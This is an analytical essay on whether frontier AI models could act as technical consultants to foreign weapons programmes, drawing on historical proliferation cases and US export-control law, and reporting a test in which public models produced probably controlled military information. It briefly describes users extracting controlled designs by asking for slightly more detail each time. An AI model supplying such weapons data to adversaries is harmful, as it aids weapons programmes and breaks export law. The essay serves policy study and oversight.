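# AI models as technical advisers to adversaries: design help for weapons and dual-use technology

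## What an expert adviser adds to a weapons or technology programme

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use them to answer technical questions, write engineering software, look for faults in designs and help revise them. Most of this work is harmless, but some of the same help would be valuable to an adversary that wants better guided weapons, better radar or its own advanced computer chips. An adversary here is a state or armed group that the country controlling a technology wants to keep from having it. Governments have tried for decades to stop such knowledge from spreading, mainly through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or information to foreign countries or persons. A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses.

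States have long acquired foreign expertise by hiring engineers, buying drawings and running spies. AI adds an adviser that anyone with an internet connection might consult. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which is mainly about whether export law already covers what a model writes, describes a future in which an adversary has an "on-demand technical consultant" that can revise designs, troubleshoot problems and tailor explanations to the user's needs. According to the article, such help would lower technical barriers in fields including advanced radar, precision weapons guidance, chip fabrication and quantum computing.

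Just Security presents this as a forecast for when "these capabilities mature". Calling a model a consultant is also a stronger claim than calling it a source of information. A manual gives every reader the same text, while a consultant examines what a particular team has built, works out why it fails and proposes what to try next. The article gives no example of a weapons programme that a model has advanced in this way. The value of such an adviser also depends on what was holding the programme up.

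### What a programme has to have

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, which Dennis published in the CIA's journal in 2013, lists what a country needs to build nuclear weapons. The list, which Dennis called incomplete, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. It also includes tacit knowledge, which analysts seldom discuss. This is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words or documents. The list also applies to most difficult engineering if its items are grouped into broader categories.

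| Barrier | What it looks like | What advice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Theory, drawings, specifications, manuals, software | A great deal, if the adviser knows the material |
| Tacit knowledge | A designer's feel for what will work, a machinist's touch | Something, above all if the adviser can see the work and correct it |
| Skilled labour | Enough engineers, technicians and machinists | Stretch a small team by taking over desk work |
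| Materials | Special metals, chemicals, nuclear material | Suggest substitutes, but supply nothing |
| Machines | Precision machine tools, chip-making equipment | Help to choose, set up and repair them |
| Test facilities | Ranges, laboratories, instruments | Help to plan tests and read the results; sometimes put a simulation in their place |
| Organisation | Money, management, suppliers, secrecy, political backing | Help with plans, much less with carrying them out |

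Advice helps most with the items at the top of the table and least with those in the middle, which require somebody to obtain a physical thing. An AI adviser might differ most from a human one in the row on labour. A visiting expert has limited hours, but an agent, which is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a simulator, can do some of the calculation and programming itself. An adversary could run several agents at once, though none can do manual work such as welding.

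Most of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, an idea that the chemist Michael Polanyi introduced in the middle of the twentieth century and summed up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis illustrates it with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on how it worked, yet other laboratories often could not build one until they had hired somebody from Berkeley. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he got one.

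The barrier posed by tacit knowledge can also shrink. In the early days of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory tended to depend on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a user today needs only training on the machine. An adversary's lack of skill may therefore turn, over the years, into a lack of equipment, which the adversary can buy, though export controls can make that harder. A list of the skills that are tacit in one decade is also a poor guide to the next.

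### How much time advice can save

Engineers rarely get a complicated device right at the first attempt. They design it, build it, test it, correct it and go round again. One such round is a design cycle, and a crude model of how long the work takes is:

total time = number of design cycles × (design time + build-and-test time)

Faster design work speeds up a programme more when testing is quick. Suppose a team spends 10 days on each design and 20 days building and testing it. An adviser who makes the design work ten times faster cuts the cycle from 30 days to 21, a saving of 30%. If the team instead tests each design in a half-day simulation, the same adviser cuts the cycle from 10.5 days to 1.5, so the team moves seven times as fast.

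The two examples have the same adviser and differ only in how long the rest of the cycle takes. In the hardware example, each round would still take 20 days even if design were instantaneous, so faster design can make the programme at most one and a half times as fast. With the half-day simulation, the limit is 21 times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program can speed up when only part of it runs faster.

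The other term is the number of cycles, and here good advice can matter more than quick advice. Suppose the hardware team would need ten cycles, or 300 days. The designer who works ten times faster would cut that to 210 days. An adviser who works no faster than the team, but whose judgement spares it three of the ten cycles, would also cut it to 210. An adviser who did both would cut it to 147. Where testing is slow and expensive, then, the most useful adviser is one who can tell a team which designs are not worth building.

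The half-day simulation saves time only if the team can trust the result, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, draws on interviews with designers of American nuclear weapons, who had some of the most powerful computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines. They told him that the programs still left out "major pieces of physics". They thought a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it, and they would not use a new program until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. Between 10 and 30 per cent of US nuclear tests checked the physics and the programs instead of trying out a weapon directly.

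Nuclear explosions are an extreme case because hardly any instrument survives close to one, but simulators for other technologies also have to be checked against physical measurements before they can be trusted. A newcomer with good software and no test records can test design changes quickly in simulation but can't tell when the results are wrong. How serious this is varies a lot with the technology, which is one reason a single answer for all weapons is unlikely to be right.

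The model also leaves out the work before the first cycle, such as finding a supplier for a special metal or putting up a building. It assumes that the rounds happen one after another, although a rich programme can run several designs in parallel. Its purpose is to help examine where an adviser would spend time, and it can be applied to some advisers from history.

### Noshir Gowadia and the Chinese cruise missile

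Noshir Gowadia's work for China came close to that of an on-demand technical consultant. He was an engineer at Northrop, the US aircraft maker, from about 1968 to 1986 and helped to develop the propulsion system and stealth features of the B-2 bomber. He continued to do classified work as a contractor until 1997, when he lost his security clearance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison*, he made six trips to China between July 2003 and June 2005 to help develop an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect by its heat, and China paid him at least $110,000. In August 2010 a federal jury in Honolulu convicted him on 14 of 17 counts, several of which concerned other countries or his taxes.

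The trial evidence described Noshir Gowadia's services as "design, test support and test data analysis", which covers most of a design cycle. The jury convicted him over two transmissions of classified information to China. One was a presentation that included an evaluation of how well a redesigned nozzle worked. The other was a computer file predicting the heat signature of a missile fitted with his nozzle, and how it would fare against an American air-to-air missile. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015) lists the names of files that the indictment accused him of e-mailing, including one called "Answers", dated March 2005. He worked with the Chinese team through a design, a revision and an evaluation of that revision. If his predictions were accurate, he also saved the team some rounds of building and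 testing.

How much Gowadia added is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say whether China ever fielded the missile, and the US Attorney in Hawaii said the full damage might never be known. Experts at the trial disagreed about whether the nozzle mattered. Gowadia testified that cruise missiles have small engines and fly low, so hiding their heat doesn't matter. The jury seems to have accepted the testimony of an Air Force colonel who had flown the F-15 fighter, who said his training included firing heat-seeking missiles at cruise missiles.

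A second dispute bears directly on AI models trained on published text. Gowadia's lawyers admitted that he had given China a design but argued that he had based it on unclassified, public information (Taipei Times, 2010). In court he spoke of open literature and students' work, and said that nobody can classify basic physics. The prosecutor, Ken Sorenson, drew the opposite lesson from the verdict. He said "we litigated know-how", meaning knowledge that a person derives wholly or partly from classified programmes and then sells.

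The conviction does not prove that the public literature was insufficient. A judge had ruled before the trial that Gowadia could not argue that the government had been wrong to classify the information. The jurors did receive instructions about material in the public domain, and the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Gowadia* (2014) found no error in them. But the verdict does not settle whether a capable engineer could have worked out unpublished information from what others had published, which is the relevant question for a model that can combine scattered sources.

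The case does show what kind of customer benefits from a single adviser. China already had the materials, the machines, the organisation, a cruise missile project to fit the nozzle to, and the means of testing it. It lacked one speciality, which the man it found had practised for decades.

China was able to hire Gowadia, which complicates any estimate of what AI would add. Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone does a task with AI than with the other means open to them. A state that can recruit someone like Gowadia already has rather good means, and the $110,000 he was paid is a small sum for a missile programme. An AI adviser might still be easier to keep secret. Customs officers X-rayed a shipping container that Gowadia had sent himself from Singapore and found a stack of papers 18 inches high. Officials later searched him at the airport and copied his laptop, and the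 FBI read his e-mails and followed his wire transfers. By contrast, Just Security argues, an adversary who types questions into a public model leaves very little evidence that an outsider could discover independently. The company that runs the model may well keep its own logs, however.

### Libya's centrifuges

Libya had advisers, drawings and hardware, but it never had a working enrichment plant. It was trying to build one with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotope that bombs require from the rest. One centrifuge achieves little, so a plant links large numbers of them into cascades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, investigated Libya's after the country renounced it in December 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) summarises more than two decades of Libyan effort.

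From the early 1980s until 1992, a resident foreign specialist helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but by Libya's own account they never produced one that ran. In January 1984, a senior Libyan official met A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani centrifuge specialist who built up a clandestine supply network. Khan explained what the technology would require and offered to sell it. At that point, his explanation mainly showed Libya how far it had to go. The official concluded that the country lacked the resources and technical capabilities, and Libya turned the offer down.

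Libya went back to Khan between 1989 and 1991 and bought design documents and some components for a model called the L-1. Libyan officials later said that the information had not been worth what they paid. After the United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya renewed its contacts with the network in 1995 and received 20 assembled L-1 machines and parts for 200 more in 1997. It did not complete a successful test of a single machine until October 2000.

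Late in 2000 Libya began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. It had finished none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Meanwhile it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of another model, the L-2, with all the supporting equipment. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, without which a centrifuge cannot work. Libya gave up the programme a year later.

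Libya took three years from delivery to get one centrifuge running, which suggests a shortage of skill. A patient adviser who could diagnose faults might have shortened that time. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told the Los Angeles Times (*Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*) that the Libyans could not even get the centrifuges they had bought to work, which is a slight overstatement given the successful test in 2000. The programme also faced the embargo, the forced move and the missing parts, which the table lists in other rows. No adviser, human or artificial, could have supplied the rotating parts.

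The history also relies heavily on what Libya told the inspectors. For the early years, the IAEA says only that Libya's statements are "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it reserves for cases where it has too little information to confirm them. Libya stopped voluntarily while the L-2 order was still arriving, so nobody knows how far the programme would have got in another ten years.

Another episode involved written knowledge alone. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Libya had worked with them, and judged that the country lacked the capabilities to design or make the components. The inspectors were still alarmed, because much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form and could easily be copied to a customer better able to use it.

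Dennis argues that even if Khan had delivered a complete weapons complex, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon. A team that relies on an AI model owned by a foreign company would be in a somewhat similar position, at least until it could run its own model.

### How much skill each programme has to learn again

Libya's failure fits an argument that two sociologists made before the details came out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing these weapons depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent them. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the textbooks would survive, but anyone starting again would be closer to reinventing the weapons than to copying them.

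Before the first atomic bombs were built, physicists expected the work to be easy once they had the nuclear material. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. American designers later told MacKenzie and his colleague that a recruit with the right physics background needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

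The Soviet bomb project is the closest thing to an experiment on what expert advice adds. In 1945 the physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. With Stalin's full backing they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his people still had to do all the same calculations and tests. He had asked for 70 staff but needed many times that number, including senior engineers to solve practical problems that the scientists could not.

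That evidence is impressive but harder to interpret than it looks, because much of the four years went into building an atomic industry in a country wrecked by war, and more design skill would not have produced the plutonium any faster. MacKenzie also notes that the stolen description helped by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. In the design-cycle model, each round took as long as before, but the team could skip some dead ends. This is probably the most realistic picture of how a good description helps a programme that can already build things.

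Staff at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, yet their first two tests, in 1953, were humiliating failures. This is weaker evidence than people sometimes suppose that weapons design depends on skill learned in person, because the failures came partly from Livermore's deliberate choice to try something different from what Los Alamos had done. The foreign record is stronger evidence, and it points the other way. As far as MacKenzie could establish, every later nuclear state succeeded with its first test, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier programme. He concedes that this counts against any strong version of the claim that such skill stays where people first developed it.

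Some of the weapons designers' testimony formed part of a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are under threat have reason to call their skills irreplaceable. The designers had also worked mostly on highly refined weapons, where small errors matter a lot. Mackenzie and Spinardi said outright in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out somebody putting together a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

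Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop a determined programme, but makes failure more frequent in the early stages, raises the cost and lengthens the schedule. He calls it a "show slower", not a show stopper. This modest claim seems to fit the evidence best. It is only partly reassuring about AI advisers, because good advice might reduce the delay.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate than they were a century ago. Imperial Germany could catch up with British battleships fairly fast, whereas China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite industrial espionage and a huge economy. On their account, a rival needs its own industrial and scientific base before stolen designs are of much use. R. Scott Kemp reaches nearly the opposite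 conclusion about gas centrifuges in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that states have repeatedly developed basic centrifuges with little foreign help, so controls on supply offer less protection than governments assume.

The two arguments are compatible, since a simple centrifuge and a stealth fighter are very different things to make. Yet both leave an outside adviser with less to do. If Kemp is right, a competent team will build a basic centrifuge anyway and advice saves it some time, and if the Gillis are right, advice alone will not get a country to a modern fighter. Libya is a difficult case for Kemp because it had a great deal of foreign help and still failed, though one could answer that buying from a catalogue is a bad way to learn and that Libya never formed the kind of team he has in mind. An adviser has most to offer between these extremes, to a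 programme that has working factories and test sites but lacks a few specialities, as China's did when it hired Gowadia.

Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that advances in communications have partly eroded tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons, a change that began before the present AI models existed. To assess the effect of AI specifically, Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, spent a year collecting the judgements of specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through a survey, interviews and a workshop. They concluded that AI was producing an evolution in the spread of such weapons, not yet a revolution, and that many of the technical hurdles remained. They relied on expert opinion because historical cases were scarce, and their findings date from September 2025, so they may be out of date given how quickly AI changes.

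Bajema and Zarka's most lasting suggestion is probably that AI may affect weapons programmes less by advising people directly than by improving machines that turn digital files into physical objects, such as 3D printers and gene synthesis equipment. This would move skill from the technician to the equipment, as happened with PCR. In the 1980s, nuclear weapons plants already used numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to a program, but according to MacKenzie they still needed good machinists.

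## A test of whether public models give out export-controlled information

The Law Reform Institute, an American legal policy organisation, tested whether publicly available frontier models would produce information that US law does not let anyone send abroad without permission. According to Just Security, the institute questioned models from four leading US developers about several categories of the US Munitions List, the government's catalogue of military equipment. It worked with an expert who had previously analysed, for the State Department, which products the rules on military exports cover. Every model produced information that the law would probably control in at least one category.

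The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards, so a determined user would probably obtain more. But the result is easy to overrate. The institute describes the test as a proof of concept, and it built nothing to check whether the answers were correct. It has kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a roadmap, and Just Security's article does not name the models or give the number of questions. A model would count as having produced controlled information "in at least one category" whether it did so once in a hundred attempts or every time.

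The test also measured whether answers were legally controlled, which is different from whether they were useful. Under the definitions below, a specific instruction for maintaining an old military vehicle can be controlled, while a general explanation of how missiles steer is not, however good it is. The result therefore shows that models give specifics that a specialist in the rules would want to restrict, but not how much an adversary would gain from them. Accuracy matters legally as well as technically, because the law controls information "required" for a weapon, and a wrong answer is hard to describe that way.

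### What the rules control

Two sets of American export rules apply to information as well as hardware. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items.

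The ITAR term for such information is technical data. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), defines the term as information required at any stage of a defence article's life, from design and manufacture to operation, testing, repair and modification. Software directly related to a defence article also counts, so a missile's guidance software, which works out where the missile is and steers it to a target, would be included. The definition excludes scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, general descriptions of a system, basic marketing information and anything in the public domain.

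Export controls thus don't restrict an explanation of how radar measures distance, but they probably do restrict a worked-out antenna design for a particular military radar. A user can move gradually from one to the other by asking a model for a little more detail each time, and no single question has to look like a request for a weapon design.

The EAR counterpart is "technology". BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes it as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can take any form, including a spoken remark, a formula or a computer-aided design file. The controls cover less than this definition, because the rule in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* applies them to technology that is "required" for items on the Commerce Control List, Commerce's catalogue of sensitive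 products.

Under BIS's definitions in the EAR, a modified version of an existing design counts as a new item, and information about the modified design becomes technology for that new item. The EAR also separate "build-to-print" technology, meaning drawings from which a capable factory can make a part unaided, from the design methodology and engineering analysis behind the drawings. A model that explains why a design fails and suggests a change supplies methodology and analysis, which a stolen drawing would not contain.

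The ITAR also control assistance itself. The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* covers giving assistance, including training, to foreign persons in the United States or abroad, in activities such as the design, engineering, testing, repair or use of defence articles. Gowadia's design and test support for the Chinese missile fits this closely. Relying on public information is less of a defence here. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns the university's academic staff that even public-domain information can fall under the definition if someone uses it to train or aid a foreign military unit.

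Just Security bases its argument on technical data and doesn't discuss defence services, although the on-demand consultant it describes looks more like a service than a document. The defence services category is hard to apply because it's unclear whether a company is "furnishing" assistance to a foreign person when its software replies automatically to a stranger.

In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition after a review of which activities of US persons "provide a critical military or intelligence advantage". The proposed wording, quoted in the National Law Review, covered assistance "including training or consulting". In June 2026 the regulation still mentioned training but not consulting. "Assistance" is broad and may include consulting anyway, but no clause plainly describes an AI adviser.

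### When an answer becomes an export

Sending controlled information out of the United States in any manner is an export. So is releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, which the rules call a deemed export. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which legally counts as an export to Canada.

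Just Security argues that these rules clearly apply to what a model writes. The definitions of technical data and technology depend on what the information is for and don't mention who or what produced it. A detailed schematic of a missile guidance system carries the same risk whether it comes from a leaked file or a chatbot.

Other lawyers are less certain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes only that the EAR definition "arguably" covers model outputs. He was responding to the June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and he doubts that remote use of a model is itself an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. Harvard Law Review's *Is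 Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

These doubts concern access to a model, while the institute's argument concerns the content of its answers. A foreign engineer who uses an American design program online has not received the program, but he has received any controlled design it shows him. Harvard Law Review accepts that a company obviously releases each answer to the user who gets it, but notes that, according to BIS, potential access to information is not in itself a release. On this reading, a company that puts a model online does not export everything the model could write, but it may commit a violation each time the model gives a controlled answer to someone not allowed to receive it. This seems the most natural way to fit the rules together, though no court or agency appears to have adopted it.

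### Who the exporter is

When a user in China asks an American model for controlled data, Just Security holds the company that developed the model and gave the user access responsible for the export, because the user is the recipient. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country, as Boeing does when it ships aircraft parts to a foreign buyer. The ITAR use the word "exporter" without defining it.

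The article limits this claim to closed models that the developer runs. The claim is harder to apply when another business builds a product on the model, because each company then controls part of what happens. A user can also become the exporter. Under the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sending technical data to a US person from within the country is not an export. But an American in Ohio who obtains a controlled answer and e-mails it to a colleague in another country has exported it.

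A developer could reply that it does not "determine and control" an answer that none of its staff chose or read. Just Security argues that the company decides whether to screen users, restrict access and install safeguards, and that this counts as control even if it is imperfect. The practical case for treating the company as the exporter is strong, because otherwise controlled information could leave the country without anyone in the United States being the exporter. But if the rules leave that gap, it is a better reason to amend them than to assume they already cover the case.

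The answer matters because civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government does not have to prove that a company intended to break the rules. Just Security concludes that a company would not automatically escape liability even if a user had tricked its model. Other duties under the EAR depend on what a company knows, and BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The government can infer that awareness if a company wilfully avoids learning the facts. Declining to test its own models therefore gives a developer little legal protection. Now that the institute has published its results, a developer would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such answers.

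### Whether the answer was already public

Models learn largely from public text, so a developer's obvious defence is that its model only repeats what anyone can read. Both sets of rules exempt public information, but on different terms. The ITAR's exemption, in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34 Public domain*, lists the channels that count:

- newsstands and bookstores
- unrestricted subscriptions
- second-class mail
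- public libraries
- patents
- open conferences in the United States
- public release with government approval
- fundamental research at accredited American institutions that they ordinarily publish

The EAR's exemption is wider than the ITAR's. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified information is exempt once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. The ITAR's list does not include ordinary websites. A drawing on a hobbyist's page could therefore be exempt under the EAR but controlled under the ITAR, and a model trained on that page has no record of how the drawing was published. The EAR still control some information posted online, such as files that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm.

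Just Security's main argument is that a model can combine scattered public facts, or reason beyond them, to produce controlled information that none of its sources contained and nobody had published. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called such a model "a reasoning engine, not a fact database".

This is the most important step in the argument and the hardest to apply. If a model combines five published facts as any competent engineer would, the result may be no more than the general engineering principles that the ITAR exempt, but the exemption looks much weaker if the combination took real insight. The regulations do not define the boundary between the two cases. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same argument about biology, but this isn't independent support because Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute.

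The article also argues that giving an answer to one user does not publish it, even if anyone can open an account. This seems right. But if the user then posts an unclassified EAR-controlled answer on an open website, the EAR no longer control it or limit its spread, although the company's original export may still have been a violation.

### The same answer for three readers

The legal result of an answer depends on who reads it and which rules apply to it. Just Security gives the example of a Canadian in Canada, a South African in the United States and a Russian in Russia who all receive the same information.

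| Reader | If the answer is EAR technology | If the answer is ITAR technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen in Canada | An export that may need no licence | An export that needs State Department approval, unless an exemption for Canada applies |
| South African citizen in the United States | A deemed export to South Africa, which may need a licence | A deemed export that almost always needs approval |
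| Russian citizen in Russia | An export that the law may prohibit entirely | An export that the law may prohibit entirely |

The same answer can be treated differently depending on the South African's residency and past citizenship. If she becomes a lawful permanent resident of the United States, she is no longer a foreign person, and showing her the answer is not an export. If instead she was once a Russian citizen, the two sets of rules give different results. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so the company has exported to South Africa. Under the ITAR, in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50 Export*, every country where she has ever held citizenship counts, so the company has exported to Russia too.

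A model provider rarely knows a user's citizenship history. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a typical registration form does not ask for nationality and that a commercial VPN, which disguises a user's location, easily defeats location checks. Even an accurate location would not reveal which passports a user has held. The provider would have to collect and verify a citizenship history for everyone who might ask a technical question.

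### The compliance trilemma

Just Security says developers face a trilemma. They cannot reliably classify each answer as the model writes it. They cannot block whole technical fields without crippling their products, because the two sets of rules cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing, emerging technologies and many other fields that students and ordinary companies work in. They also cannot ignore the rules, because they may be legally responsible for the exports.

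Classification is difficult partly because human experts can take hours over a single item, and partly because any filter for something rare also blocks many harmless items. Suppose, using invented figures, that users ask a model a million technical questions and 100 of the answers contain controlled information. The developer installs a classifier, an automatic filter that detects and can block a category of request or answer. It catches 95% of the controlled answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. That means it blocks 95 controlled answers and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one blocked answer in 106 contains controlled information. Five controlled answers still get out, and under strict liability each could be a violation. Tuning the classifier to catch those five would usually block still more harmless answers.

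Better models may make classification easier. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports promising preliminary results from using language models to sort items into Commerce Control List categories. The institute wanted further tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. Sorting a described product is simpler than judging half a page of new engineering advice, but a model that can write the advice can probably learn to recognise much of it. Better classification won't identify the user, so the developer would still need identity checks, which are expensive and unpopular but require no new technology. The trilemma is therefore less absolute than Just Security suggests, at least for a few very sensitive subjects where a developer could ask users to prove who they are.

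The problem is easier to manage inside the companies. Staff use models before release, sometimes without the public version's safeguards, and many of them are foreign nationals. Giving one of them an answer containing export-controlled information could be a deemed export. But an employer already knows its employees' nationalities, and Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors have long used. Under such a plan, the company screens staff, logs what they ask the model, limits access to sensitive systems, trains people in the rules and audits the results.

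For public models, the article proposes that the agencies set strict expectations for the technologies that matter most to security and looser ones for broad classes of dual-use items, instead of seeking perfect compliance in every field. In setting these expectations, the agencies would consider whether foreign models offer the same help. Developers would get incentives to build good controls and to work with the government on the worst risks.

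This is sensible, but it means openly accepting that some controlled answers will reach foreign users. It also requires the agencies to decide which answers would do the most harm, and the institute's test can't help with that because it sorted answers by legal status. A risk-based policy would need evidence about usefulness: whether the answer was correct, whether the adversary lacked it, and whether a lack of information was holding the programme up.

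### Free speech and safety testing

American export controls on written answers also raise a First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the amendment probably protects text that people produce using a language model. They also argue that restricting access to models through a developer's programming interface would be a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens. Courts are especially hostile to such restraints. The conclusion carries some extra weight because both work at AI safety organisations, which have no obvious interest in finding the government's powers weak.

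The free-speech objection is strongest against a rule that requires a company to obtain a licence before its model may answer foreigners at all. It is weaker against a penalty for giving a missile design to a foreign military engineer, because existing rules already forbid a human engineer to do the same. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the debates that followed the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. Harvard Law Review regards the exemption for widely available software as a way of writing First Amendment values into the EAR. Much of the free-speech dispute therefore depends on whether a newly composed answer counts as public information. A narrow rule about specific weapons data seems likely to survive a free-speech challenge, but a ban on discussing whole fields of engineering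 does not.

Export controls can also hinder tests of what models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem in tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals. If a model gives a controlled answer during a test in San Francisco, showing it to a British colleague in the same room may be an export. Government approval can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, exclude the foreign experts and accept a worse test, or risk breaking the law.

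The difficulty is greater under the ITAR than under the EAR. Commerce lets companies share some biological information without a licence with nationals of Australia Group countries, which coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. The State Department requires approval for almost any export of technical data, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. Either agency can authorise repeated transfers to named people over several years, which helps an established team more than an outside expert needed at short notice. In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

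The same restriction presumably applies to the Law Reform Institute. If its expert was right about the answers, the institute could not freely show them to a researcher in London or Toronto who wanted to check them. Secrecy about the categories already makes the test hard to repeat, and the law would make it even harder for researchers abroad.

Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep the controls because they think the threat of liability gives companies a reason to find out what their models will disclose before the public does. They propose clear guidance, faster review of licence requests and narrow exemptions for approved testers with foreign staff, subject to record-keeping and audits. These changes would preserve the incentive and remove most of the obstacle to testing, provided that the agencies could tell a real safety test from a pretext.

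### Controls on models and controls on answers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that control lists identify military and dual-use items that meet specific technical specifications. In its description of AI development, developers set goals, prepare data, choose a method and then train the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. They can then build the system into software for uses that include military equipment. Officials can fairly easily apply a specification to a finished system for a particular military task, but a general-purpose model has no such task and produces its answers only when someone asks for them.

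Tech Policy Press makes the related criticism that the rules assume one party transfers an identifiable item to another, while a model is a service that anyone can call at any time. This criticism is stronger against controls on access to a model than against controls on its answers. Each answer is an identifiable piece of information sent to one recipient, which export law can deal with in principle. This is difficult in practice because the company sends out enormous numbers of answers, and nobody reads most of them first.

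The US government has so far concentrated on the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule placing the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the underlying legal authority remained intact. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order likewise named two whole models. Harvard Law Review observes that it did not refer to individual outputs or to the controlled items they might help someone build. That month Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called on Commerce to explain publicly what threat it was addressing and whether other models might face similar restrictions.

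Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department appears to have issued public guidance on model outputs since the institute asked for it. In August 2026 the official definitions of "technical data" and "technology" still did not mention AI. A developer that finds a controlled answer in its own tests must therefore decide for itself whether giving such answers to users has counted as exporting.

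## Guided rockets in Yemen and drone swarms in Russia

The Law Reform Institute's testers asked models for controlled information but were not trying to build anything with it. Evidence about people who were building weapons comes largely from the companies that run the models, because they can examine what their users ask. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a long report on misuse operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report deals with harms such as hacking and fraud, but six cases involve conventional weapons, a category Anthropic had not reported on before.

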